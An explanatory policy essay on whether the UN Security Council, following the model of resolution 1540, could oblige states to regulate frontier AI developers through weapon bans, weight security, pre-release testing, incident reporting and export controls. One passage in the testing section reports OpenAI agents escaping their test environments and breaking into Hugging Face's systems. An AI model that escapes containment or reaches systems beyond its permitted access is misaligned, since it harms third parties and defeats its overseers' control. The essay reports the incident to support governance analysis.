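# The UN Security Council and Privately Built AI: Can Duties Placed on States Bind Frontier Developers?

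## What the Security Council can order, and who builds frontier AI

The United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states, has the main responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. It can give orders that every member state has agreed in advance to obey, whereas the General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, can for the most part only recommend. The Council's orders go to states, but the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from private companies, which are not UN members and have not signed its treaties. If the Council wanted such a company to test a model before release, or to report a serious accident, it would have to work through governments or find a way to bypass them.

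On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told a Council debate that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it had reached the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and for independent oversight, and named a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the bodies for this work. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the independent organisation Security Council Report. Most of the diplomacy is at an early stage. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many of the 2025 conversations were still about terminology and key concerns rather than concrete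 measures.

### The Charter articles that matter

The Council's authority comes from the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. In Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for keeping the peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. Its power to bind them rests mainly on Article 25, in which they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions, even if they had no vote on them.

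The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Under Article 39, it first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define a "threat", so the Council decides what counts as one. It can then recommend or decide on measures. Article 40 allows provisional steps to stop a situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers all measures short of armed force, including sanctions. Its open-ended list of examples runs from breaking off trade to cutting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Article 42 covers force. The UN has no army, so the Council uses that article to authorise peacekeepers, coalitions or regional organisations to act, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains. An order about AI companies would most naturally rest on Article 41.

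Under Article 48 of the Charter, the Council may require action from all members or only some. The leading AI companies are based in very few countries, so the Council could in theory address only those countries. Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over duties under any other international agreement, so a government could not cite a trade or investment treaty to justify leaving a company alone. Because Article 103 covers only international agreements, it does not address conflicts between a Council decision and a national constitution.

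The obvious objection is Article 2(7), under which nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. How a country licenses or inspects its own software companies looks very much like such a matter. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a government's objection is weaker once the Council has found a threat to the peace and acted on it. The government could still argue that a general order to pass new laws is not an "enforcement measure".

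A Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*.

### Resolutions, statements and meetings

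Only some of the texts the Council issues are orders, and news reports often blur the difference. The clearest example is a Chapter VII resolution, a decision that the Council takes after finding a threat to international peace and that all UN members must carry out. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) describes the wording that leaves the least doubt as a finding under Article 39, then the words "acting under Chapter VII", and then the verb "decides" in the paragraphs that are meant to bind.

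The verb in a resolution's paragraph is a better guide to whether it binds states than the chapter of the UN Charter the resolution cites. "Urges" and "invites" create no duty, and "calls upon" is ambiguous. A resolution is called binding if some of its paragraphs are, even if others are not. For example, Resolution 1803 of 2008 tightened the sanctions on Iran, which states had to apply. It also called on states to be vigilant about public financial support for trade with Iran, but this was not compulsory.

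Lawyers and governments have argued for half a century about whether the Council can bind states without using Chapter VII. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice reasoned that Article 25 must reach beyond enforcement action, since Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding and Article 25 would otherwise be superfluous. France and Britain rejected that reading at the time and held that only decisions taken after an Article 39 finding bind the members. The dispute resumed in 2024 over resolution 2728, on Gaza. *Binding or Not* (2024) recounts that the United States, which had abstained, called the resolution non-binding, while China and Mozambique maintained that all Council resolutions bind. It therefore seems fairly clear that explicitly using Chapter VII in a resolution on AI companies would deprive reluctant governments of an easy excuse,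 trigger the exception in Article 2(7), and give national authorities firmer legal ground for acting against a private firm.

A non-binding resolution goes through the same vote and carries the same kind of number, but it only encourages states to act. On 19 October 2026, all fifteen Council members voted for a resolution in this style, a Greek draft on children in armed conflict. It urges states to do more at home to meet their existing duties to prevent abuses, including those committed with digital technology, according to a Chinese business-news report, 每经网's *安理会一致通过决议 呼吁防范利用数字技术侵害冲突中儿童* (2026).

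A presidential statement is a text that the Council's president issues on behalf of the whole Council at a formal meeting. Members agree on it by consensus, without a vote. CFR Education's teaching guide *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)* describes such statements as not legally binding, and Security Council Report found no example that members had clearly meant to bind anyone. Sievers and Daws (2016) disagree. In *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, they argue that legal force should depend on content, not format, because the Charter uses only the word "decisions" and never "resolution". They list statements from 2015 that contain demands, including one that the armed group Boko Haram stop fighting and release its captives. They accept, however, that the Council puts most of its mandatory provisions in resolutions. The statement closest to AI, a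 Swiss text of October 2024 on science and technology, contained no demands, only the Council's commitment to consider scientific advances more systematically.

The Council also holds briefings, which are formal meetings where it hears from invited speakers. It invites those from outside the Council, known as briefers, under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure to give it information. The UN publishes a record, but briefings create no new legal duties. The Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, was a briefing.

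An Arria-formula meeting is even less formal. It is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. In March 1992 he could find no formal way for the Council to hear a Croatian priest who had witnessed the war in Bosnia, so he invited members to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) traces how the practice spread, reaching 22 meetings in 2019. These meetings usually leave no record and produce no outcome. The UN Secretariat says they are not an activity of the Council, and members may stay away. *No quorum necessary for “Arria-formula” meetings* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) reports that four of the fifteen members did so when a meeting was held on Ukraine in March 2015. Members sometimes use the format because they cannot agree to meet formally. In March 2018 the Council voted down a briefing on human rights in Syria, and an Arria-formula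 meeting began immediately afterwards.

### Frontier developers and their host states

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are some months behind, and they publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer.

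A frontier developer's host state is the state whose law governs the company because it is incorporated or operates there. The United States and China are by far the most important host states. Britain and France also matter, though less, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral is based in France. All four states are permanent members of the Council.

Governments, rather than private companies, led the development of nuclear weapons, the technology that people most often compare with AI. The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Companies such as DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, worked on it as government contractors. In 1946 Congress gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and of the plants that produced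 it. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese bombs also came out of state programmes. When governments later negotiated limits on these weapons, they owned what they were negotiating about.

AI has moved in the opposite direction. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Much of the change is due to money. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone. Industry's models that year were on average 29 times larger than those of academic institutions. The money also drew researchers, and around 70 percent of new PhDs in AI now go into industry, up from some 20 percent two decades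 ago.

Chesterman concludes that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. He acknowledges the counterargument that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies to strengthen themselves. A Chinese developer may therefore not be private in the same sense as an American one.

Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many companies and civil society groups join the international discussions, but states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the texts contain and how to carry them out. This is compatible with Chesterman's account, because Natorski describes who makes international commitments and Chesterman describes who holds the technology. Early nuclear negotiators rarely faced this gap, because the same governments made the commitments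 and held the technology.

### Three routes from the Council to a company

**National law** is the longest route and legally the most orthodox. The Council requires states to make private parties under their jurisdiction do something or stop doing it. This duty on states is called an indirect obligation. Each state then passes a law, or uses one it already has, and a national agency enforces it with licences, inspections and penalties. The company deals only with its own country's law, not with the Council. The leading precedent is resolution 1540 of 2004, on weapons of mass destruction. Security Council Report argues that because the Charter refers to "states" and not to "governments", the duty extends to legislatures and courts at local as well as national level. In a federal country like the United States, that includes many state and local lawmakers. The weakness of this route is that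 if a state passes no law, or passes one and does not enforce it, the company has nothing to obey.

The Council can also **name the company** on a sanctions list. States must freeze the assets of listed people and companies or restrict dealings with them. Governments carry out these sanctions, even when the target is a private party. When the Council imposed an arms and petroleum embargo on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, in 1993, member states had to stop the sales. Similarly, a bank freezes a listed party's account because its own government requires it to. It is uncertain whether the listed party itself has a legal duty to the Council. The Council has often written as if it does, but the Charter does not address non-state actors and, according to Security Council Report, no consensus has emerged.

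Finally, the Council can **ask** a company's executives to brief it, or use a statement or the non-binding paragraphs of a resolution to call on industry to adopt some practice. Any commitment that follows is voluntary. A company that declines breaks no law, though it may harm its reputation or its relations with its host state. Asking is by far the quickest of these routes, and the only one that doesn't need a government to act on the Council's behalf.

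Opinion on whether any of this could constrain frontier developers falls into four camps. Some want the Council to oblige every state to control the AI developers in its territory, much as it did for materials related to weapons of mass destruction. Sceptics expect that plan to produce laws and reports without changing what companies choose to train and release. Others want the Council to address the companies directly, since they have the knowledge and make the decisions. A fourth group thinks a body of fifteen states, five of them with a veto, should not make rules for AI companies at all.

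## How resolution 1540 makes states regulate private parties

The Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004 because it worried that terrorists would get hold of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and that private businesses were already selling the means to make such weapons, mostly to governments. The best-known case was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the former head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, who supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through a loose group of brokers. The brokers bought parts from private workshops, some in countries with no law against the trade.

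### A machine shop in Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, had a factory in Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), BSA Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, brought the firm an order for parts that its staff believed were for oil and gas. Tahir also sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines. After the factory finished each part, Tinner took back the drawings and deleted them from its computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets.

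SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not a controlled material, and made 14 types of component. Between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent them in four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. In October 2003, inspectors in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, filled with parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

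The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for. That finding calls for some caution, because The Washington Times (2004) reported that the prime minister's son controlled the company. But it may still be right. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board could not confirm from photographs that the seized parts came from a centrifuge, because similar parts are used in many ordinary machines. Malaysia had no dedicated export-control statute until 2010, so an official who opened the boxes before they left the country would probably have had little legal ground to stop them.

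International law offered little help. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and different rules, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led scheme of 2003 to intercept suspicious shipments, was voluntary and open only to invited states. President George W. Bush asked for a Council resolution in a speech to the General Assembly that year, and a US draft circulated among the five permanent members from December, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The Council adopted the text unanimously on 28 April, although SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* notes that most delegations had reservations about the Council legislating for all other states.

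### What each paragraph requires

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) has a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and a footnote with three definitions. In the preamble, the Council finds that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It then imposes the main duties in the plainest binding form, acting under Chapter VII and using the verb "decides".

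Paragraph 1 restricts governments' own conduct by forbidding them to support non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

Under paragraph 2, every state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. A state that passes such laws but never enforces them has not met the duty. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.

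Paragraph 3 matters most to ordinary businesses. It requires "domestic controls", the national laws and checks that apply to lawful companies as well as to criminals. States must:

- (a) account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- (b) protect them physically;
- (c) run border controls and police work that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
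- (d) control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport that go with them, check who the end user is, and punish violations with criminal or civil penalties.

The last two items fit the Khan network closely. Tahir was a broker, and the parts passed through Dubai on their way to Libya.

Paragraph 4 creates a committee of all fifteen Council members to report on how states carry out the resolution. It also "calls upon" states to submit a first report within six months. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes reporting as an obligation, but the Council used a weaker verb for reporting than for the controls.

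Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with states' rights and duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention, or change the responsibilities of the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Without this paragraph, a government could have argued that the resolution overrode those treaties under Article 103 of the Charter.

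Paragraph 6 deals with control lists, which name the goods, software and technology that a company may not export without a licence. An export-control system can hardly work without such a list, yet the Council only "recognizes the utility" of these lists and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". In the 2004 debate, Pakistan insisted that non-members did not have to accept lists drawn up by closed groups of supplier countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. None of the three groups Pakistan named had more than 40 members at the time.

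In paragraph 7, the Council recognizes that some states will need help and invites others to offer it. Its 2001 resolution on terrorism did not recognize this need, and the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012) says the Council added this recognition to ease some governments' concerns about taking orders of this kind.

Industry appears by name only in paragraph 8(d), which calls on states to find ways to "work with and inform industry and the public" about their obligations. Even here, the Council does not address companies directly.

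In paragraph 11, the Council says it intends to monitor the results closely and to take further decisions if necessary. Several governments had feared that a Chapter VII text might serve as an excuse for using force against states that failed to comply. Britain replied that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision", and Germany said that paragraph 11 provides for one. A state that ignores the resolution therefore faces no automatic consequence. The Council would have to vote again, and any permanent member could veto the proposal.

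### Why a licensed company may not be a "non-State actor"

A footnote to resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any private company. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that the definition can still include an ordinary commercial firm, such as one that transports chemical weapons without the required government authorisation.

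A company with the authorisation falls outside the definition, so the ban in paragraph 2 does not apply to it. The nuclear powers needed this exception. The United States government, for example, uses private contractors to build missiles and run weapons laboratories, and would otherwise have had to outlaw their work.

SCOPE is a harder case because it was a registered company in a state that neither licensed nor clearly prohibited its work. One could argue that it acted under Malaysia's lawful authority because it broke no law, or that it lacked that authority because no official had approved the work. The footnote doesn't settle the point. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst refer to "necessary" authorisation, which only makes sense where a state already requires authorisation. So whom the definition covers depends partly on the national laws that the resolution requires states to adopt.

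Paragraph 3 mostly avoids this difficulty because it never mentions non-State actors. It requires states to control the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", whoever holds them. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that this covers states and industry as well as terrorist groups. The footnote defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or are on a state's own control list, and that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery. This includes dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications.

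The same distinction would matter in a resolution on AI, because frontier developers train their models lawfully in their host states. A resolution that copied only paragraph 2 would reach people who steal a model or use it for a banned purpose, but not the company that built it. To bind the developer, the Council would need something like paragraph 3.

Resolution 1540 may already apply to AI in a limited way. Its definition of related materials includes "technology", so a state could put an AI model that helps to design a chemical weapon on its control list, and paragraph 3 would then apply to the model. But the duty would concern the spread of those weapons and nothing else the model might do.

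### One exporter, from the Council to the courtroom

Corvane Pumps, an invented company in an invented country, makes leak-proof pumps from a corrosion-resistant alloy. Chemical plants buy them to move acids, but someone could also use them to make nerve agent.

The first step is paragraph 3(d) of resolution 1540, which obliges Corvane's government to control exports. Nothing changes for Corvane at this stage.

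The country's parliament then passes an export control act. The act makes it an offence to export listed goods without a licence. It lets the trade ministry write the list, customs officers open shipments, and courts impose fines or prison terms. Britain had a real law of this kind before resolution 1540. A 2003 order under its Export Control Act prohibited exporting listed goods, software and technology without a licence.

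The ministry then adopts the control list of the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that coordinate their controls on equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. The list includes corrosion-resistant reactor vessels and certain pumps like Corvane's, so those pumps now need a licence.

A foreign distributor orders forty of the pumps for a fertiliser plant. Corvane's export manager finds the model on the list and applies for a licence, attaching a signed statement from the plant about how it will use them. Officials check whether the plant exists and whether a plant of that size needs forty pumps. They may refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it on condition that the buyer does not resell the pumps. The bank and the shipping company also have duties, because paragraph 3(d) covers financing and transport.

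Two years later, government inspectors visit Corvane and compare its serial numbers with its licences. They find that six pumps left the country labelled as spare parts. Corvane pays a fine, and prosecutors charge the export manager, who knew about the false labels. The company can appeal only to its own country's courts.

The ministry could also require Corvane to keep an inventory and lock its warehouse, under paragraphs 3(a) and (b). The ministry largely decides how much to require. The Council wants measures that are "appropriate" and "effective", so a government can reasonably demand far less of a pump maker than of a plutonium store. The Stimson Center notes that many people have questioned these words because countries differ over what is appropriate.

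The Council can order the state to regulate companies, but it does not itself write the statute, decide on the licence, inspect the warehouse or fine the company. If parliament never passes the act, the state is in breach of the resolution, but Corvane can ship its pumps without breaking any export law. If parliament passes the act but the ministry leaves pumps off the list, it is unclear whether even the state is in breach.

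It is also uncertain how much such a system would have hindered SCOPE. A control list works best when the exporter knows what it is selling, and SCOPE's managers apparently did not. The check on end users looks more promising, because SCOPE's customer was a trading company and a licensing officer could have asked which oil or gas project needed thousands of identical aluminium parts.

### The 1540 Committee and its experts

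Paragraph 4 created the 1540 Committee, which collects states' reports and helps arrange assistance. The Committee's mandate is temporary, although the duties on states have no end date. The Council first set the mandate at two years, then extended it by two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended it to 30 November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports the Committee's work.

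A small group of experts does much of the detailed work. *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, traces the group to the 2008 renewal, while the Stimson Center dates its formal creation to 2011. Experts turned the resolution into a matrix, a long checklist that helps each state see what it has to do. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least a first report, though a report does not prove enforcement.

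The Committee and its experts cannot investigate companies, nor can they freely investigate states. Expert groups attached to other Council committees may approach governments on their own initiative, but the Stimson Center found that the 1540 group has no agreed mandate to do so. The group also cannot tell a government which of the gaps in its controls is the most dangerous. The Committee mostly waits for a state to request help, then matches it with a donor or joins a training course. States can also ask their peers to review their controls, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017.

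Even written guidance has come slowly. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide. The Committee approved its first guide in September 2025, according to its chair's published statement to the Council two months later. The guide covers export controls under paragraph 3(d), and states are free to disregard it.

### Outreach to industry

Governments have acted on paragraph 8(d) mainly through conferences. Germany and UNODA held the first one for industry associations in 2012, with participants from the nuclear, chemical, biological, finance, transport and aerospace sectors. The series became known as the Wiesbaden process (the Stimson Center dates its start to 2011), and regional meetings followed from 2016. Companies attend by choice and take on no legal duties there. At the meetings, officials can explain the rules and hear from the people who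 have to apply them.

In March 2026 a vice president of the logistics company DHL met the Committee's experts and described how the company screens shipments, customers and vendors, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). DHL checks names against UN, US and European Union sanctions lists, and applies central policies to all its divisions, which operate in more than 220 countries and territories. A multinational that works this way may follow the practices of strict countries even in lax ones. That depends on the company, however, and a small workshop like SCOPE has no such policies.

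A newer programme, the Erlangen Initiative, does similar work with universities. One of its concerns is intangible technology, meaning designs and know-how that people can pass on by email or in a lecture, with no shipment for customs officers to inspect. AI models would pose the same problem, since a developer or a thief can send a trained model abroad as a file.

AI was on the agenda at two of these events, a Japanese-Philippine forum on export controls in March 2026 and a symposium at the University of Warwick in June. UNODA has also been seeking funds to build an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled goods. The discussion is mainly about how AI changes the risk of weapons spreading and how it might help with enforcement, and much less about controls on the companies that develop AI.

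### A committee without a chair

Elected members of the Council normally chair its committees. Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, chaired the 1540 Committee in 2025, but it started 2026 without a chair, as did all the others. Members negotiate the posts as a package, and they could not agree on the committee for sanctions on Iran. China and Russia maintain that those sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, while France, Britain and the United States maintain that they are back in force. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council's president, a role that rotates monthly, has been filling in and doing only the most urgent work. The posts were still empty on 19 August 2026. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, quotes elected and incoming members calling the delay the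 longest in the Council's history.

The 1540 Committee still functions, but only to a limited degree. The United States delivered its annual briefing in March. Britain, the committee's vice-chair since 2011, got a work programme for 2026 adopted with a single draft, after six revisions had failed the year before. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who handles 1540 matters, told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement.

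Six of the nine expert posts were filled as of March, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The experts also need the Committee's approval for their proposals, and any member can block it by objecting. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants it to direct them strictly.

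States are still bound by their duties, but these troubles slow the work of checking on states and helping them comply. By December 2027 the Committee must complete a comprehensive review of how states are implementing the resolution. It has begun to update its matrices and has asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026.

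## The case for a duty on states to control AI developers

The best argument for copying resolution 1540 is speed. Less than five months after the United States first circulated a draft, every UN member had a legal duty to control its own exporters. Treaties take much longer. More than ten years passed between the first UN talks on supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI. A treaty also binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but resolution 1540 bound all three from the day the Council adopted it.

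Binding every state matters because an AI developer could avoid one country's rules by working in another. A. Q. Khan's nuclear brokers did much the same when they placed orders in countries that had no law against the trade. If a developer's home government required safety tests, the developer could open a subsidiary and rent computing power in a country that did not. The Council could pass a single Chapter VII resolution requiring every government to prevent this.

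Governments would enforce the controls on developers, because they have police, courts and tax inspectors and the Council has none. Baker also considers a treaty that would place duties directly on corporations, but expects that states would still have to do most of the enforcement.

States would also have far fewer companies to watch than under resolution 1540, which has to reach every pump maker and machine shop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies, because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and very expensive data centres. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield accepts that this argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training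 spread over many sites, made frontier models easier to build.

Even the veto helps the argument in one respect, because each of the main host states can block a resolution. One could therefore pass only if the governments that had to apply it to the leading developers at least tolerated it. The United States and China already share a narrow interest in keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In May 2026 they were planning a protocol for this purpose, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, though that is still a long way from supporting a binding resolution.

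### What resolution 1540 already covers

The ban in paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 applies to non-State actors whatever tools they use. Someone who makes nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who uses a textbook. It is less clear whether governments must also control the chatbot.

States must control an AI model if it counts as "related materials" under Security Council Resolution 1540. To count, the model must be useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery, and it must be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list.

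A model that gives real help in designing a pathogen passes the usefulness test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The listing test is harder to pass. Nicolini finds in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles and drones, does not explicitly address AI. So a model on no national list is probably outside the definition.

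A lawyer could also argue that a trained model falls outside the footnote altogether, because the footnote mentions "technology" but not software. In export control, "technology" usually means technical information, such as blueprints, and control lists treat software as a separate category. In January 2025, however, the US Commerce Department put the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models on its control list under the heading of technology. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

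Adding a model to a national list would therefore probably bring it under paragraph 3, but only in the state that added it. Other states would not have to follow, because paragraph 6 merely encourages them to keep lists. Even in the state that listed the model, the effect might be modest. An export licence covers sending the weights abroad, but a foreign customer who uses a chatbot never receives the weights. Export-control systems also generally exempt published information, which could include open-weight models.

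Two scholars have compared resolution 1540 with AI, and both find the resolution too narrow, though for different reasons. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, accepts that an autonomous system can count as a "means of delivery" if it was specially designed to carry one of the banned weapons. But Punzi thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use AI, because all its provisions concern things made specifically to spread such weapons. This reading seems too strict. The words "specially designed" belong to the definition of means of delivery, but related materials only have to be usable for weapons, which is why an ordinary chemical pump can need a licence.

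Nicolini argues that AI is neither a means of delivery nor a related material under resolution 1540. AI can improve a missile or a drone, but it does not carry anything. Nicolini says related materials have always meant things like toxins, chemical precursors and specialised equipment, and that no state has treated AI as one of them. Past practice matters when interpreting a resolution, but the footnote defining related materials also includes technology, and a government could add an AI model to its national control list at any time. Nicolini also sets aside AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, which is the use that fits the resolution best.

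Nicolini's argument is stronger for other kinds of AI-enabled weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, may have chosen and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human control. Experts still dispute this, but resolution 1540 would not have applied because the drone was a conventional weapon. The resolution also does not cover an AI system that breaks into a company's servers, or one that its developer can no longer control, unless nuclear, chemical or biological weapons are involved.

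### An illustrative resolution, clause by clause

The clauses below are an illustration modelled on resolution 1540, not a draft from any government.

The Council would first have to find a threat to the peace. France made an argument of this kind at a Council meeting in September 2026, reasoning that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within reach of more people, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University. But NYU CIC's *Aware but Unwired* describes the question of when AI amounts to a threat under Article 39 as underdeveloped.

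The resolution would also have to define which developers it covered. The usual method is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Belfield reports that 10^26 operations had emerged as a standard by 2024. A regulator can know how much computation a model will use before training starts, whereas the model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. But computation is a rough proxy for danger, since a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a larger general one. The threshold would also need regular updates.

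States would have to make it a crime for non-State actors to use AI to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for a prohibition of this kind on biological weapons in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Many States could simply amend the laws they passed under resolution 1540. The ban alone would require almost nothing of a developer that did not knowingly help such actors. To change a developer's conduct, parliaments would also have to require developers to block dangerous requests, check the identity of customers who want help with sensitive biology, and tell the police about apparent attempts to build a weapon.

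A duty to secure model weights would require a state to write a security standard into law and give an agency the power to inspect developers and fine them. A developer would have to limit which employees can copy the weights, vet those employees, and protect its data centres against intruders. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security that a law could use. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. To reach the top levels, which guard against theft by foreign governments, a company may need help from its own country's intelligence services.

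A clause on guarding model weights is hard to apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. The Council would have to exempt these models or require states to forbid the publication of any above some level of danger. An exemption would leave a large gap, but a ban would fall heavily on Chinese developers, and China could veto it.

To require testing before release, each host state would have to name an evaluator, set the tests, and let the evaluator block a model that fails. Under a strict version based on Belfield's proposals, a developer would notify the government before a large training run and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do for their plants. The developer would then give outside testers access to the model and wait for permission to release it. The computer scientist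 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

Neither the United States nor China, the leading host states, was ready to carry out such a duty in mid-2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* found that no American institution was clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. An executive order that June began creating a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process was voluntary. China also lacked an evaluator with clear authority. A resolution could give both governments a reason to create one. However, a government could claim to comply by sending companies a questionnaire if the Council borrowed the word "appropriate" from resolution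 1540.

Testing before release may also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. To prevent accidents like this, the clause would have to cover training and internal use as well.

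Under an incident-reporting duty, a state would have to specify which incidents count, set a deadline for reporting them, choose an authority to receive the reports, and pass the serious ones to other governments. A developer would have to monitor its systems, keep logs, and report accidents even when doing so would hurt its business.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries also agree on shared definitions, notification procedures and reviews after an incident. Governments can only share what they know, and a duty on companies to report incidents would give them more to share. A Council resolution could require all states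 to impose that duty. This is probably the easiest clause to defend because it would not forbid or delay any model.

**Export control** would require a state to license transfers of powerful models' weights, and perhaps of the advanced chips used to train them. A developer would need a licence before copying its weights to a data centre abroad, and cloud companies would have to check who was renting large amounts of computing power. Baker considers chips the most practical thing to control because officials can count them, track them and deny them to buyers, which is much harder with data or algorithms.

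Belfield would also use chips as leverage. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Resolution 1540 has no such automatic penalty. But many governments would probably resist a rule that could cut off their chip supply, and resist it even more strongly than Pakistan resisted the supplier countries' control lists.

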